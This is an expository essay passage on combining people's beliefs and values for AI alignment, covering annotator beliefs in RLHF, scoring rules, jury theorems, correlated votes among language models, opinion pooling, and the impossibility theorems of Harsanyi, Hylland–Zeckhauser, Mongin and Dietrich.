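Annotators' beliefs about the AI also affect their preferences. A self-driving car might have to choose between a short road along a cliff and a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives well and worse if it doesn't, so an annotator who overestimates the car's skill will recommend the cliff road. The same could happen with a chatbot if one annotator trusts it to get a drug dose right and another doesn't.

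Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, build this into the model of preferences. They keep the Bradley–Terry form, but score each action by how well things would go if the agent the annotator imagines carried on from there. They then bound the damage from a mistaken belief:

J(mistaken) ≥ J(best) − δ / (1 − γ)

J is the total reward the trained agent can expect, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. J(best) is the highest J that training could achieve with any labels for the same comparisons. δ is the annotator's error about the value of one action in one situation, measured against the beliefs that would produce this best agent. If γ is 0.9 and δ is 1, J is at most 10 below J(best). The theorem assumes noiseless comparisons of single steps and an agent that learns each situation separately, so it doesn't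 directly cover language models, which generalize from one situation to another.

Dandekar and colleagues also simulated annotators in a small grid world with a cliff, where the agent made random moves at a fixed rate. Accurate beliefs about that rate gave the best result at three of the four rates tested. When the agent made no random moves, labels from an annotator who knew this led to an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 from one who thought half the moves were random. When half the moves were random, the accurate annotator's labels led to −7.36, compared with −8.45 from one who assumed none were. At a rate of 10%, however, labels from an annotator who wrongly assumed no random moves led to a higher return than an accurate annotator's (3.11 against 1.47), and larger errors didn't always lower the return more than smaller ones.

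The human study began with 259 recruits. After attention checks and some random trimming to equalise the groups, 46 people remained in each of three groups. One group first watched a self-driving car obey the law and overtake safely. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving.

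The group that saw the crash preferred cautious driving more than the group that saw the safe car did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In random pairs of one person from each group, the person who saw the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw the safe car. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

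It's not certain that the videos worked by changing beliefs. Participants also wrote about which skills the car needed to learn, and GPT-4 rated the crash group's answers as less favourable about safety, which supports the belief explanation. But watching a crash could also make people mind crashes more, and nobody asked participants how likely they thought a crash was, so the study itself faces the identification problem.

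Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators a representative sample of what the AI currently does. This seems sensible either way, because annotators can hardly judge an AI's plans well without knowing what it can do.

### Do annotators have preferences to begin with?

All of this assumes a stable w × p to divide. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that often there isn't one, because people answer questions even when they have no opinion, or make up an opinion on the spot. In one widely used dataset, an annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

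In a second dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were. When the same annotator rated two prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. These errors don't simply average out, since the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the rest did. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would produce a better reward model.

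Some of this instability may come from beliefs. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to maximise power by manipulating boron while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues count this as a preference constructed from surface wording. But an annotator who knew little about reactors could have stable values and still mistake the second request for one about efficiency.

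A forced comparison can also create a preference where there was none. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysians accept or reject each of three responses to a prompt separately, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one response. This is little evidence of several well-founded viewpoints, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce a figure of about 80%. The result does show that people often find several responses acceptable, which a developer won't learn by asking only for the best one.

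### Asking for the probability

The most direct remedy is to ask people how likely the harm is and reward accuracy. A scoring rule does this in a way that makes honesty the best policy. Suppose Ben reports a probability q, and later loses (1 − q)² points if the harm occurs and q² points if it doesn't. If his real belief is p, his expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on what Ben reports, and the squared term is smallest when q = p. If his real belief is 0.2, he expects to lose 0.16 points by reporting it honestly and 0.25 by reporting 0.5.

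This only works if somebody eventually finds out what happened, so the developer would have to follow up with users or wait for a study. It also requires Ben to care only about his points. If his report helps decide what the assistant does, he may accept losing 0.09 points to exaggerate the danger.

State-dependent utility is a problem here too. According to Tsakas, almost all methods for eliciting beliefs assume that the reward is worth the same in every state. If a payment would be worth half as much to Ben when somebody has been hurt, the probability he does best to report falls from 0.2 to 0.11. This distortion is probably small for annotators with no connection to the user.

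Rewards for accuracy change what people report, as in Bullock and colleagues' experiment on partisan beliefs. But a scoring rule only gives people a reason to report what they sincerely believe, even if their values have shaped that belief.

### Stating the facts and asking again

Alternatively, the developer can put the facts in the prompt and repeat the comparison. A prompt that puts the chance of harm at 5% would persuade Ben but not Cal. This shows only that Ben's weight is below 20 and Cal's is above 20. By varying the figure, the developer would find that Ben switches at 10% and Cal at 2.5%, which gives their exact weights of 10 and 40. This is a practical version of the 1983 method.

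This works only if people accept the stated figure. If Ben is sceptical and moves only halfway to it, from 20% to 12.5%, his expected harm is 1.25 and he still refuses. The developer would then wrongly conclude that he weighs harm as heavily as Cal does.

People's values must also stay the same. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) assumes that new information changes beliefs but not tastes. However, the experiment on immigrants' use of welfare suggests that new information sometimes leads people to change their standards.

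Annotators' ratings are erratic, so some people will change their answer for no reason. A developer should also repeat the question to a second group without the added fact, and count only how much more often the first group switches.

### Asking for reasons

Asking people why they chose as they did takes less effort. Ben might write that the advice would hurt a lot of users, while Cal might write that even rare injuries are unacceptable. Chua and colleagues collected a short justification for every rating. Some developers use people's reasons to write a constitution, a list of principles for the AI.

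The objection is that people may not know their own reasons. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes a classic experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but they explained their choices by describing differences in quality that didn't exist, and nobody mentioned position.

Wu found something similar among people doing RLHF annotation. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked a reasonable explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. After the swap, they praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer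 was a planet.

This is a serious problem for taking reasons at face value, but it doesn't make them worthless. Some participants who missed the swap still gave reasons that matched their original choice, so they apparently remembered something real about it. People also seem to know their own views better on subjects they care about. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, they noticed between a third and a half of the swaps, compared with 9% here. The objection also applies to choices. Someone who will defend either response probably had no strong preference between them, so a developer who discards the reasons and keeps the choices is still training on weak data.

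Developers can test whether a stated reason is the real one by checking what it predicts. If Ben refuses because he thinks harm is likely, he should switch when the prompt puts the chance at 5%, while Cal, who objects even to rare harm, should not. If people who give Ben's reason switch no more often than people who give Cal's, the reasons are probably rationalizations. None of the annotation studies described here ran this test, although it needs only one extra question per annotator.

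## Why do factual opinions combine differently from preferences?

If a thousand people follow the drug advice, researchers can count the injuries and see whether Ana and Cal's estimate of 5% or Ben's estimate of 20% was closer. But counting injuries can't show whether harm deserves the weight of 10 that Ana and Ben give it or the 40 that Cal does.

Developers can therefore judge a rule for combining probabilities by its accuracy, using the same squared penalty as the scoring rule for Ben's reports. The average of the three probabilities is 10%. If a user comes to no harm, the members' squared errors average 0.015, and the group's squared error is 0.01. If the user gets hurt, those figures are 0.815 and 0.81. The group's error is always smaller than the members' average error when members disagree. The average weight on harm, 20, may be a reasonable compromise, but it can be more accurate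 than Cal's 40 only if a correct weight exists.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, distinguish two grounds for choosing a rule for combining opinions. On epistemic grounds, the group's opinion should reflect the evidence and track the truth, so a pharmacologist's estimate of the harm should count for more than a layperson's. On procedural grounds, the group's opinion should represent the members fairly, which may require equal weights. Both grounds can apply to beliefs, but only the procedural ones seem to apply to values, so the group should find a fair compromise between Ana's and Cal's weights.

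### When a majority is right more often than its members

The classic argument for trusting groups on factual questions is Condorcet's jury theorem, also from 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. Then the majority is more likely to be right the more people vote, and its chance approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number of voters n,

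P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The sum runs over every number of correct votes k that makes a majority, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n.

| Voters | Majority is right if p = 0.6 | Majority is right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The votes behave like tosses of a biased coin. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time gives more tails than heads in about a quarter of runs of 11 tosses, but rarely in runs of 101. The same effect harms the group when voters are wrong more often than right, because adding voters then makes the wrong answer nearly certain, as the last column shows.

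Independence is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but they may still make the same mistakes because they have read the same evidence or learned the same concepts. Suppose the published evidence is sound for 80% of drugs and misleading for the other 20%. Each voter is right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 20% of the time when it is misleading, or 60% overall. A majority of 11 such voters would be right 74% of the time, almost as often as the theorem predicts. But a majority of 101 would be right only 80% of the time, and a million voters would do no better, because they would nearly always be wrong about the drugs with misleading evidence.

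It can help to convert a group into an equivalent number of independent voters. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the formula N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With a correlation of 0.1, 101 voters count as about nine independent ones. If nine independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 73% of the time. At that correlation, a group of any size counts as at most ten independent voters.

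Developers who ask a panel of AI models to vote face the same problem. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking whether a program is correct. They model each vote as a hidden score that falls above or below a cutoff. For downloadable models from different families, the hidden scores had an average correlation of about 0.6. In a simplified version of their model, where all voters are equally accurate, even an infinitely large majority has an error rate of

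Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is now the correlation between hidden scores. With a correlation of 0.6, models that are each right 80% of the time could not get above about 86% by majority vote.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), the majority of three models' calls on shares was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model. It would have been right 64.9% of the time if the models' errors had been independent. Voting helps a little when errors overlap less. In *Measuring Public Participation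 in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers were right 84.7% to 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. About a quarter of each classifier's errors were ones that neither of the others made.

### Two ways to average probabilities

A yes/no vote ignores how confident people are, whereas opinion pooling combines their probabilities. Its two best-known forms are linear pooling, which takes a weighted average of the probabilities, and geometric pooling, which multiplies them.

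Linear: P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

Geometric: P(s) = c × P₁(s)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ

Here A is any claim, and s is one complete possibility, such as "harm" or "no harm". The weights w add up to 1, and the constant c makes the group's probabilities for all the possibilities add up to 1.

Suppose one person gives a claim a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.5, and both have equal weight. Linear pooling gives 0.70. Geometric pooling takes √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671 for the claim and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224 against it. It then divides the first by the sum of the two, which gives 0.75.

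Now suppose both people see a test result that is nine times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, the 0.9 becomes 0.5 and the 0.5 becomes 0.1. The linear pool is then 0.30. But if the group pools first and then updates its 0.70, it gets 0.21. Geometric pooling gives 0.25 in either order, because the test result divides each person's odds by nine and so divides the geometric mean of their odds by nine.

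This table compares the two methods, leaving aside rules that give one person all the weight.

| Property | Linear | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| If all members agree about everything, the group agrees with them | Yes | Yes |
| If all members give one claim the same probability, so does the group | Yes | No |
| The group's probability for a claim depends only on members' probabilities for that claim | Yes | No |
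| Pooling and updating give the same result in either order | No | Yes |
| If all members think two events are unrelated, so does the group | No | No |

Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) illustrate the second property in *Opinion Pooling* with two weather forecasters who both put the chance of no rain at 50%. One thinks heavy rain is twice as likely as light rain, and the other thinks the reverse. Geometric pooling over the three possibilities puts the chance of no rain at about 51%, although neither forecaster believes this.

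A pooling rule that produces a single probability can have the first, third and fourth properties together only if one person's opinions always become the group's. This result resembles Arrow's theorem, and in both cases a designer has to decide which property to give up.

There are good arguments for keeping the fourth. Dietrich and List warn that without it, somebody could sway the group by choosing when to release a piece of information. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, consider groups whose members share values but differ in opinion, and extend to them the argument that an agent who doesn't update by Bayes' rule can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

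Elkin and Pettigrew are less sure that order should never matter. If one of two equally expert people expected the new evidence more than the other did, that person now has a better track record, so perhaps the group should trust them more. In the example above, pooling before updating gives the same 0.21 as averaging the updated opinions with 74% of the weight on the second person, who found the test result less surprising. Shifting the weights this way seems sensible if they represent reliability, but if the group chose equal weights to be fair, a test result is no reason to change them.

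They also describe an accuracy argument for linear pooling. If the group's probabilities are not a weighted average of the members', there is an alternative set that every member expects to be more accurate, and if they are, there is no such alternative. This is a good reason to use linear pooling when all members have to accept the group's opinion, but it relies on what the members expect, and they could all be wrong.

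### Pooling the evidence instead

Averaging estimates can be badly misleading when people have different evidence. Suppose Ana's 5% comes from the records of 400 patients, 20 of whom were harmed, while Ben's 20% comes from the records of 20 other patients, four of whom were harmed. The average of their estimates is 12.5%, but in their combined records 24 of 420 patients were harmed, which is 5.7%. Since both weigh harm at 10 and the benefit of answering is 1, the assistant would refuse if it used the average (an expected harm of 1.25) and answer if it used the combined records (0.57).

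Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* that groups should combine evidence in this way, counting each piece exactly once. If Ben's 20 patients were already among Ana's 400, the right figure would be Ana's 5%.

The amount of evidence matters even when people agree. In one example, Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 coin tosses and Beatrice has seen three heads in ten, so both estimate the chance of heads at 30%. Averaging their estimates also gives 30%, but it doesn't show how firmly the group should hold that opinion. If the next ten tosses all land heads, the share of heads rises to 36% for a group that has seen all 110 earlier tosses, and to 65% for one that has seen only Beatrice's ten.

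Pooling the evidence requires people to share it and to know where it overlaps. Often a group has only the final probabilities, for example when a developer asks annotators only for a number. The group must then guess how much independent evidence the numbers represent. Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling when everybody has the same information but interprets it differently, and multiplicative pooling when each person's information is private. They argue that if every expert on a panel gives a claim 90% because of separate evidence, the group's probability should be higher than 90%, which no average of their probabilities can be.

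Multiplicative pooling multiplies people's probabilities without taking a root. In its simplest form, it gives 0.9 for the pair at 0.9 and 0.5, because it treats the person at 0.5 as having no evidence. But the result depends heavily on what people believed before they saw the evidence. Suppose Ben and a colleague each put the chance of harm at 20%, based on separate evidence. If both started at 50%, each has found evidence that the drug is safer than they thought, and their combined estimate should be 6%. If both started at 5%, the known rate of harm for similar drugs, each has found evidence of danger, and their combined estimate should be 54%.

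In practice, people's evidence usually overlaps in part. *Aggregating forecasts* describes a method that takes the geometric mean of forecasters' odds and raises it to a power. The most accurate power was between 1.16 and 3.92, which would move the geometric pool for the pair at 0.9 and 0.5 from 0.75 to between 0.78 and 0.99. A power above 1 makes sense if each forecaster knew something the others didn't, but the range is so wide that a developer would need past data on similar questions to choose a value.

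### Why honest people still disagree about facts

Under some conditions, a factual disagreement cannot persist. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved this for two people who update by Bayes' rule and have the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either receives private information. If their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the two probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

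The theorem works because an opinion carries information. Suppose two people both gave a claim a probability of 0.5, and one has since moved to 0.9. The other can infer that this person has seen strong evidence, and should move too, even without seeing that evidence. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted by Econlib (2015), call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

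But people can agree without having used all their evidence. Suppose two coins are tossed, and Ana sees one while Ben sees the other. Both will put the chance that the coins match at 50%. They learn nothing from hearing each other's estimate, so they agree on 50%, although they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw.

Real disagreements often last much longer than the theorem suggests. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk hardly converged, so at least one of the theorem's conditions didn't hold. Nobody updates perfectly by Bayes' rule, and the groups may also have started with different priors, for example about how often new technologies turn out to be as dangerous as people fear. Each side may also have doubted that the other was reasoning well, and so learned little from the other's estimate.

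Philosophers disagree about whether different priors are a mistake. According to the uniqueness thesis, which Elkin and Pettigrew discuss, a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude to any claim. If so, two people with the same evidence and different probabilities can't both be reasonable. Others think the same evidence can support several reasonable opinions. A related dispute concerns what to do on discovering that an equally capable person disagrees. Some philosophers would give both opinions equal weight, while others think someone who reasoned correctly may keep their original opinion.

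An AI that serves people with different priors can't wait for them to agree. Pooling their evidence won't fully resolve their disagreement, because somebody still has to choose a prior. That choice matters less as evidence accumulates, so it matters most for questions like AI catastrophe, where there is little direct evidence.

### Do values have a truth to track?

The contrast between beliefs and values has so far assumed that there is no correct weight to put on harm. If moral claims can be true or false, Ana's 10 and Cal's 40 might be estimates of the same quantity, and a group could combine them the way it combines probabilities.

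People often talk as if moral questions had correct answers. They argue about right and wrong, give reasons, and sometimes conclude that they used to be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the jury theorem doesn't require moral facts that are independent of human minds. A truth that a society has constructed would be enough, provided it exists before the vote and doesn't depend on the result.

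Some philosophers doubt that political and moral questions have correct answers. A judgment of taste may only express a desire, and so may a judgment about how much weight to give harm. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out a problem with using the jury theorem to argue that the public should decide how AI behaves. Supporters of public control often start from uncertainty about whether moral questions have correct answers, but the theorem assumes that they do. If they do, the theorem could also apply to a panel of moral experts, so it doesn't favour the public.

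If a correct weight exists, the usual practice of treating conflicting annotations as noise around one truth is right in principle, even for values. The developer of an AI that serves a group should then look for the people with the best moral judgment, give them more weight, and perhaps discount Cal as an outlier. If no correct weight exists, Cal isn't making an error, and discounting Cal's view is unfair. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that when developers can't show that an AI's rules are correct, they might instead justify the rules politically, on the grounds that the people affected had a say in them.

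But even if moral truths exist, developers can't easily use the methods that work for facts. They can check a forecaster's record against what happened, but moral judgment has no comparable record, so they have no agreed way to tell whether Ana or Cal is the better judge. They also can't check that people are right more than half the time on moral questions. Moral errors are probably highly correlated as well, because people raised in the same society learn the same prejudices. In a society where most people accepted slavery, polling more of them would only have made the wrong answer more certain.

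A developer who believes in moral truth therefore has little basis for weighting people unequally on questions of value, and may weight them about equally, as a developer who only wants to be fair would. Some factual disputes are similar, since nobody can yet score a forecast about the year 2100. So the practical difference between beliefs and values depends partly on how soon, if ever, someone can check the answer.

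Even without moral truth, a vote about values can also have a correct answer, because people can be right or wrong about what serves their own interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions of the jury theorem in which each voter makes this judgment. If each voter is right more often than not, a majority vote in a large group will usually pick the option that serves most of them. But the vote can't show that the majority's interests should win, so if answering serves Ana and Ben and harms Cal, the group still needs a view about fairness.

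Developers can make clear which kind of question they are asking annotators. "Which response is better?" could mean which is more accurate, which is better for the annotator, or which is morally right. The first question has a correct answer and the second probably does too, but whether the third does is disputed. If annotators interpret the question differently, no single aggregation rule suits all their answers.

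## Can a group pool beliefs and values separately and still respect unanimity?

A group that wants accurate beliefs and a fair compromise on values could pool the two separately, then choose the option with the highest expected utility. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved a theorem that supports this method for people who share the same beliefs. He assumed that every member maximises expected utility, that the group does too, and that all of them use the same probabilities. He also assumed that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

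U_group(x) = a₁U₁(x) + … + aₙUₙ(x) + b

The group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant b, because of two facts. First, the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, so its utility depends only on theirs. Second, if a fair coin toss decides between two options, each member's expected utility is halfway between the utilities of the two, and so is the group's.

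Ana and Cal both put the chance of harm from the drug advice at 5%, so the theorem applies to them. Answering has a net value of 0.5 for Ana and −1 for Cal, which averages −0.25. If they average their weights on harm first, they get 25, and the net value is 1 − 25 × 0.05, which is also −0.25. The two methods give the same result whenever everyone assigns the same probability.

The theorem doesn't fix the weights, which can even be negative, although stronger versions of the Pareto principle rule this out. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, recount two objections by Amartya Sen to reading the theorem as a proof of utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. The weights might change whenever people's utilities change, and the utilities describe attitudes to risk, which may differ from welfare. Mongin, an economist and philosopher, later proved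 versions with fixed weights. A forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, uses the theorem to argue against adding a separate term for equality to the utility function of an AI that serves humanity.

Pooling beliefs and values separately can override a unanimous preference when beliefs differ. Suppose Ben and Cal are the only principals, and the answer about the drug has a benefit of 2.5. Each expects a harm of 2, so both want the assistant to answer. But their average probability is 0.125 and their average weight is 25, so the pooled expected harm is 3.125 and the assistant refuses. Ben accepts the risk because he thinks the harm is fairly mild, and Cal accepts it because he thinks the harm is rare.

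### A bridge that everybody wants

In a starker example, two people, A and B, are deciding whether to build a bridge that may or may not bring crowds. Both assign a value of 0 to not building it.

| | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of the bridge with crowds | 9 | −11 | −2 |
| Utility of the bridge without crowds | −11 | 9 | −2 |
| Believed chance of crowds | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Expected utility of the bridge | 7 | 7 | |

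A's expected utility from the bridge is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−11) = 7, and B's is 0.1 × (−11) + 0.9 × 9 = 7, so both want it. Yet their utilities sum to −2 whether or not the crowds come, so a group that weights them equally will reject the bridge however it pools their beliefs.

Unequal weights can solve the problem for this bridge. If A's utility counts for 60% and B's for 40%, the bridge is worth 1 with crowds and −3 without, so the group builds it if the group's probability of crowds is above 75%. But the group will then overrule its members on some other plan.

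### What the impossibility theorems establish

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, assume that the group maximises expected utility and that its decision procedure has four properties:

- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
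- If all members hold the same beliefs, the group holds them too.
- The group never chooses an option when everyone prefers another available one.

They prove that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs has all four. One person's probabilities always become the group's, however the group combines values.

Other theorems drop the assumption of separate pooling and address whether, for one fixed set of opinions, any expected-utility preferences for the group would respect unanimity. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved a result of this kind for two people in 1989. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives a precise version. Suppose two people have different probabilities, and neither person's utilities are a rescaled or reversed copy of the other's. If the group must prefer whatever both strictly prefer, it has to copy both the probabilities and the utilities of one of them. If the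 group must also side with a person who has a preference when the other is indifferent, no expected-utility preferences meet both requirements, not even a copy of one person's.

*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) obtains similar results for larger groups using Savage's theory of choice. If nobody's utilities are a combination of other people's, the group must take its probabilities from one person. If nobody's probabilities are a combination of other people's, it must take its utilities from one person. When both conditions hold, it must take both from the same person. Some compromises can remain possible when people's opinions overlap enough that these conditions fail.

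Ben and Cal meet the conditions of the two-person theorem because they differ about both the chance of harm and how much the harm matters compared with the benefit. An assistant that maximises expected utility and always respects their agreement must therefore adopt all of Ben's views or all of Cal's.

### Why the proof works

The proof begins with Harsanyi's step. When a fair coin decides between two plans, the expected utility is still the average of the two plans' expected utilities, so the group's expected utility for any plan must be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. But the members now use different probabilities to calculate their expected utilities.

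To see why this causes trouble, suppose an ordinary bridge brings crowds only if a resort opens on the far bank. The theorems cover every conceivable plan, including one that would bring crowds only if the resort stays closed. This table adds A's and B's expected utilities for each outcome in each situation.

| | Bridge with crowds | Bridge without crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Resort opens | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−11) = 7 | 0.9 × (−11) + 0.1 × 9 = −9 |
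| Resort stays shut | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × (−11) = −9 | 0.1 × (−11) + 0.9 × 9 = 7 |

If a group had beliefs and values of its own, each entry would be the probability of the row times the utility of the column. Crowds that added value in one row would then add value in the other. Here the group values crowds at 7 if the resort opens and −9 if it doesn't, because the sum gives A's wishes nine times as much weight as B's in the situation A thinks likely, and a ninth as much in the situation B thinks likely.

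Changing the weights doesn't solve this. In any table made by multiplying a row number by a column number, the two diagonals have equal products. If A's expected utility has weight a and B's has weight b, the diagonal products here differ by 32ab, so they are equal only if a or b is zero, which means ignoring A or B.

The group could keep the table as it is and let the value of crowds depend on the resort. Mongin shows that unanimity then causes no conflict, but the identification problem now applies to the group itself, so nobody can say what it believes. Adding information that determines the probabilities largely restores the impossibility. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991) found in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* that, in that case, two people can compromise only under very restrictive conditions.

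### Agreement for opposite reasons

Anyone who wants a group agent with coherent beliefs and values therefore has to give up the full Pareto principle. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, circulated from 1997) argues that this is no great loss, because some unanimous preferences deserve no authority. Unanimity is spurious when people agree on an option because their differences in belief and in value cancel out.

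In Mongin's own bridge story, a poor country with old traditions borders a rich, fast-changing one, and an international organisation will pay for a bridge between them if the poor country's people agree. Some of them want the bridge because they expect it to let in goods and newcomers that will end the old way of life. The others want it because they expect it to add a little convenience while leaving the old way of life, which they value, intact. Mongin thinks the organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build.

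He argues that anyone who judges on the group's behalf needs reasons, and a bare preference isn't a reason. For instance, people may want a bridge without having thought about how it will affect trade. Under the Pareto principle, the judge can draw only on what the members prefer and why. When their reasons conflict, the judge needs another principle to choose between them, and the Pareto principle doesn't contain one.

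This argument leaves open whether the bridge is a good idea, whereas equal-weight pooling rejects A and B's bridge because it adds a principle for comparing their gains and losses. The argument also doesn't depend on anyone being irrational. Mongin shows that if two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, Savage's theory guarantees infinitely many cases in which they agree for opposite reasons.

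Mongin also extends the argument to cases without uncertainty, where it is less convincing. Suppose everyone knows the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor better off. Some people want only the first effect and put up with the second, while others want only the second and put up with the first. Mongin denies that their agreement settles whether to build the bridge. But in many ordinary compromises, each side accepts something it dislikes in exchange for something it wants more. Nobody is mistaken about what they will get, and any positively weighted sum of their utilities is higher with the bridge.

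### The duel, and a narrower principle

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) restricts the Pareto principle to agreements that rest on shared beliefs. Its example is a duel between two gentlemen. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85% sure of winning, so each expects at least 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1 and prefers to fight. They can't both be right about their chances, and their summed utility is −4 whoever wins. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society shouldn't cite the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that society should stop it.

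Their restricted principle applies when all members agree on the probability of every outcome of the options they are comparing. If everyone is then indifferent between two options, the group must be too. The corresponding principle for preferences would cover Ana and Cal's agreements about the drug but not Ben and Cal's agreement to answer.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that a group satisfies this principle exactly when its utilities are a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. The result about probabilities is surprising because the principle seems to concern only values. The proof uses events that everyone considers 50% likely. Each member is indifferent between winning a prize if such an event happens and winning it if it doesn't. The group must therefore be indifferent too, so it must also consider the event 50% likely.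 The rest of the proof extends this to other probabilities.

The theorem allows dictators and negative weights, which further conditions can exclude. But it does answer Gilboa and colleagues' political worry that, if no compromise were possible, a ruling party might feel excused from representing anyone but its own voters.

### When shared beliefs hide different evidence

People can also agree on a probability that their combined evidence refutes. Mongin describes an urn in which a few balls, say 10%, are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back, then estimate the chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even.

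If both draw white, each thinks the other probably drew black, so each puts the chance of an even total at 10%. An observer who knows the set-up can infer from these answers that both drew white, and so be certain that the total is two, which is even. The restricted principle would still require the group to accept 10%, a figure both members would reject if they talked to each other.

Pivato and Tchouante (2024) raise the same objection in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, calling it "complementary ignorance". Dietrich gives a political example. Some people believe Brexit will harm the economy because they think government advisers said so and told the truth. Others believe it because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. The two groups reach the same conclusion from conflicting beliefs about the advisers.

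Dietrich therefore applies the Pareto principle only when people share all their beliefs. He also requires the group to update by Bayes' rule when everyone learns the same fact, and to change its preferences only slightly when its members change theirs slightly. With at least three possible states of the world, the only rules that satisfy these conditions combine values linearly and beliefs geometrically.

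Dietrich illustrates the difference with another duel. The first man has the same utilities as before, but the second doesn't mind dying and values it at 0. Either the first man is stronger, the second is stronger, or the second has a better weapon. The first man gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Both then learn that the second man doesn't have a better weapon. The table shows the group's expected utility for the duel when both men have equal weight.

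| How the group forms its beliefs | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the men's latest probabilities | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Averages once, then updates the average | −0.75 | 0.08 |
| Pools geometrically, in either order | −0.74 | 0.01 |

With linear pooling, the group rejects the duel if the men update first and accepts it if the group updates its earlier average.

Geometric pooling avoids this reversal, but it lets the group overrule people who agree on the relevant probability. In the earlier example, two forecasters each gave a 50% chance of no rain, but pooling raised it to about 51%. If they are offered a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't rain and loses $1.02 if it does, and they care only about the expected payout, both will decline, but the group will accept. Dietrich conjectures that the only sensible rules satisfying both his updating condition and the restricted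 principle of Gilboa and colleagues take all the group's beliefs from one person.

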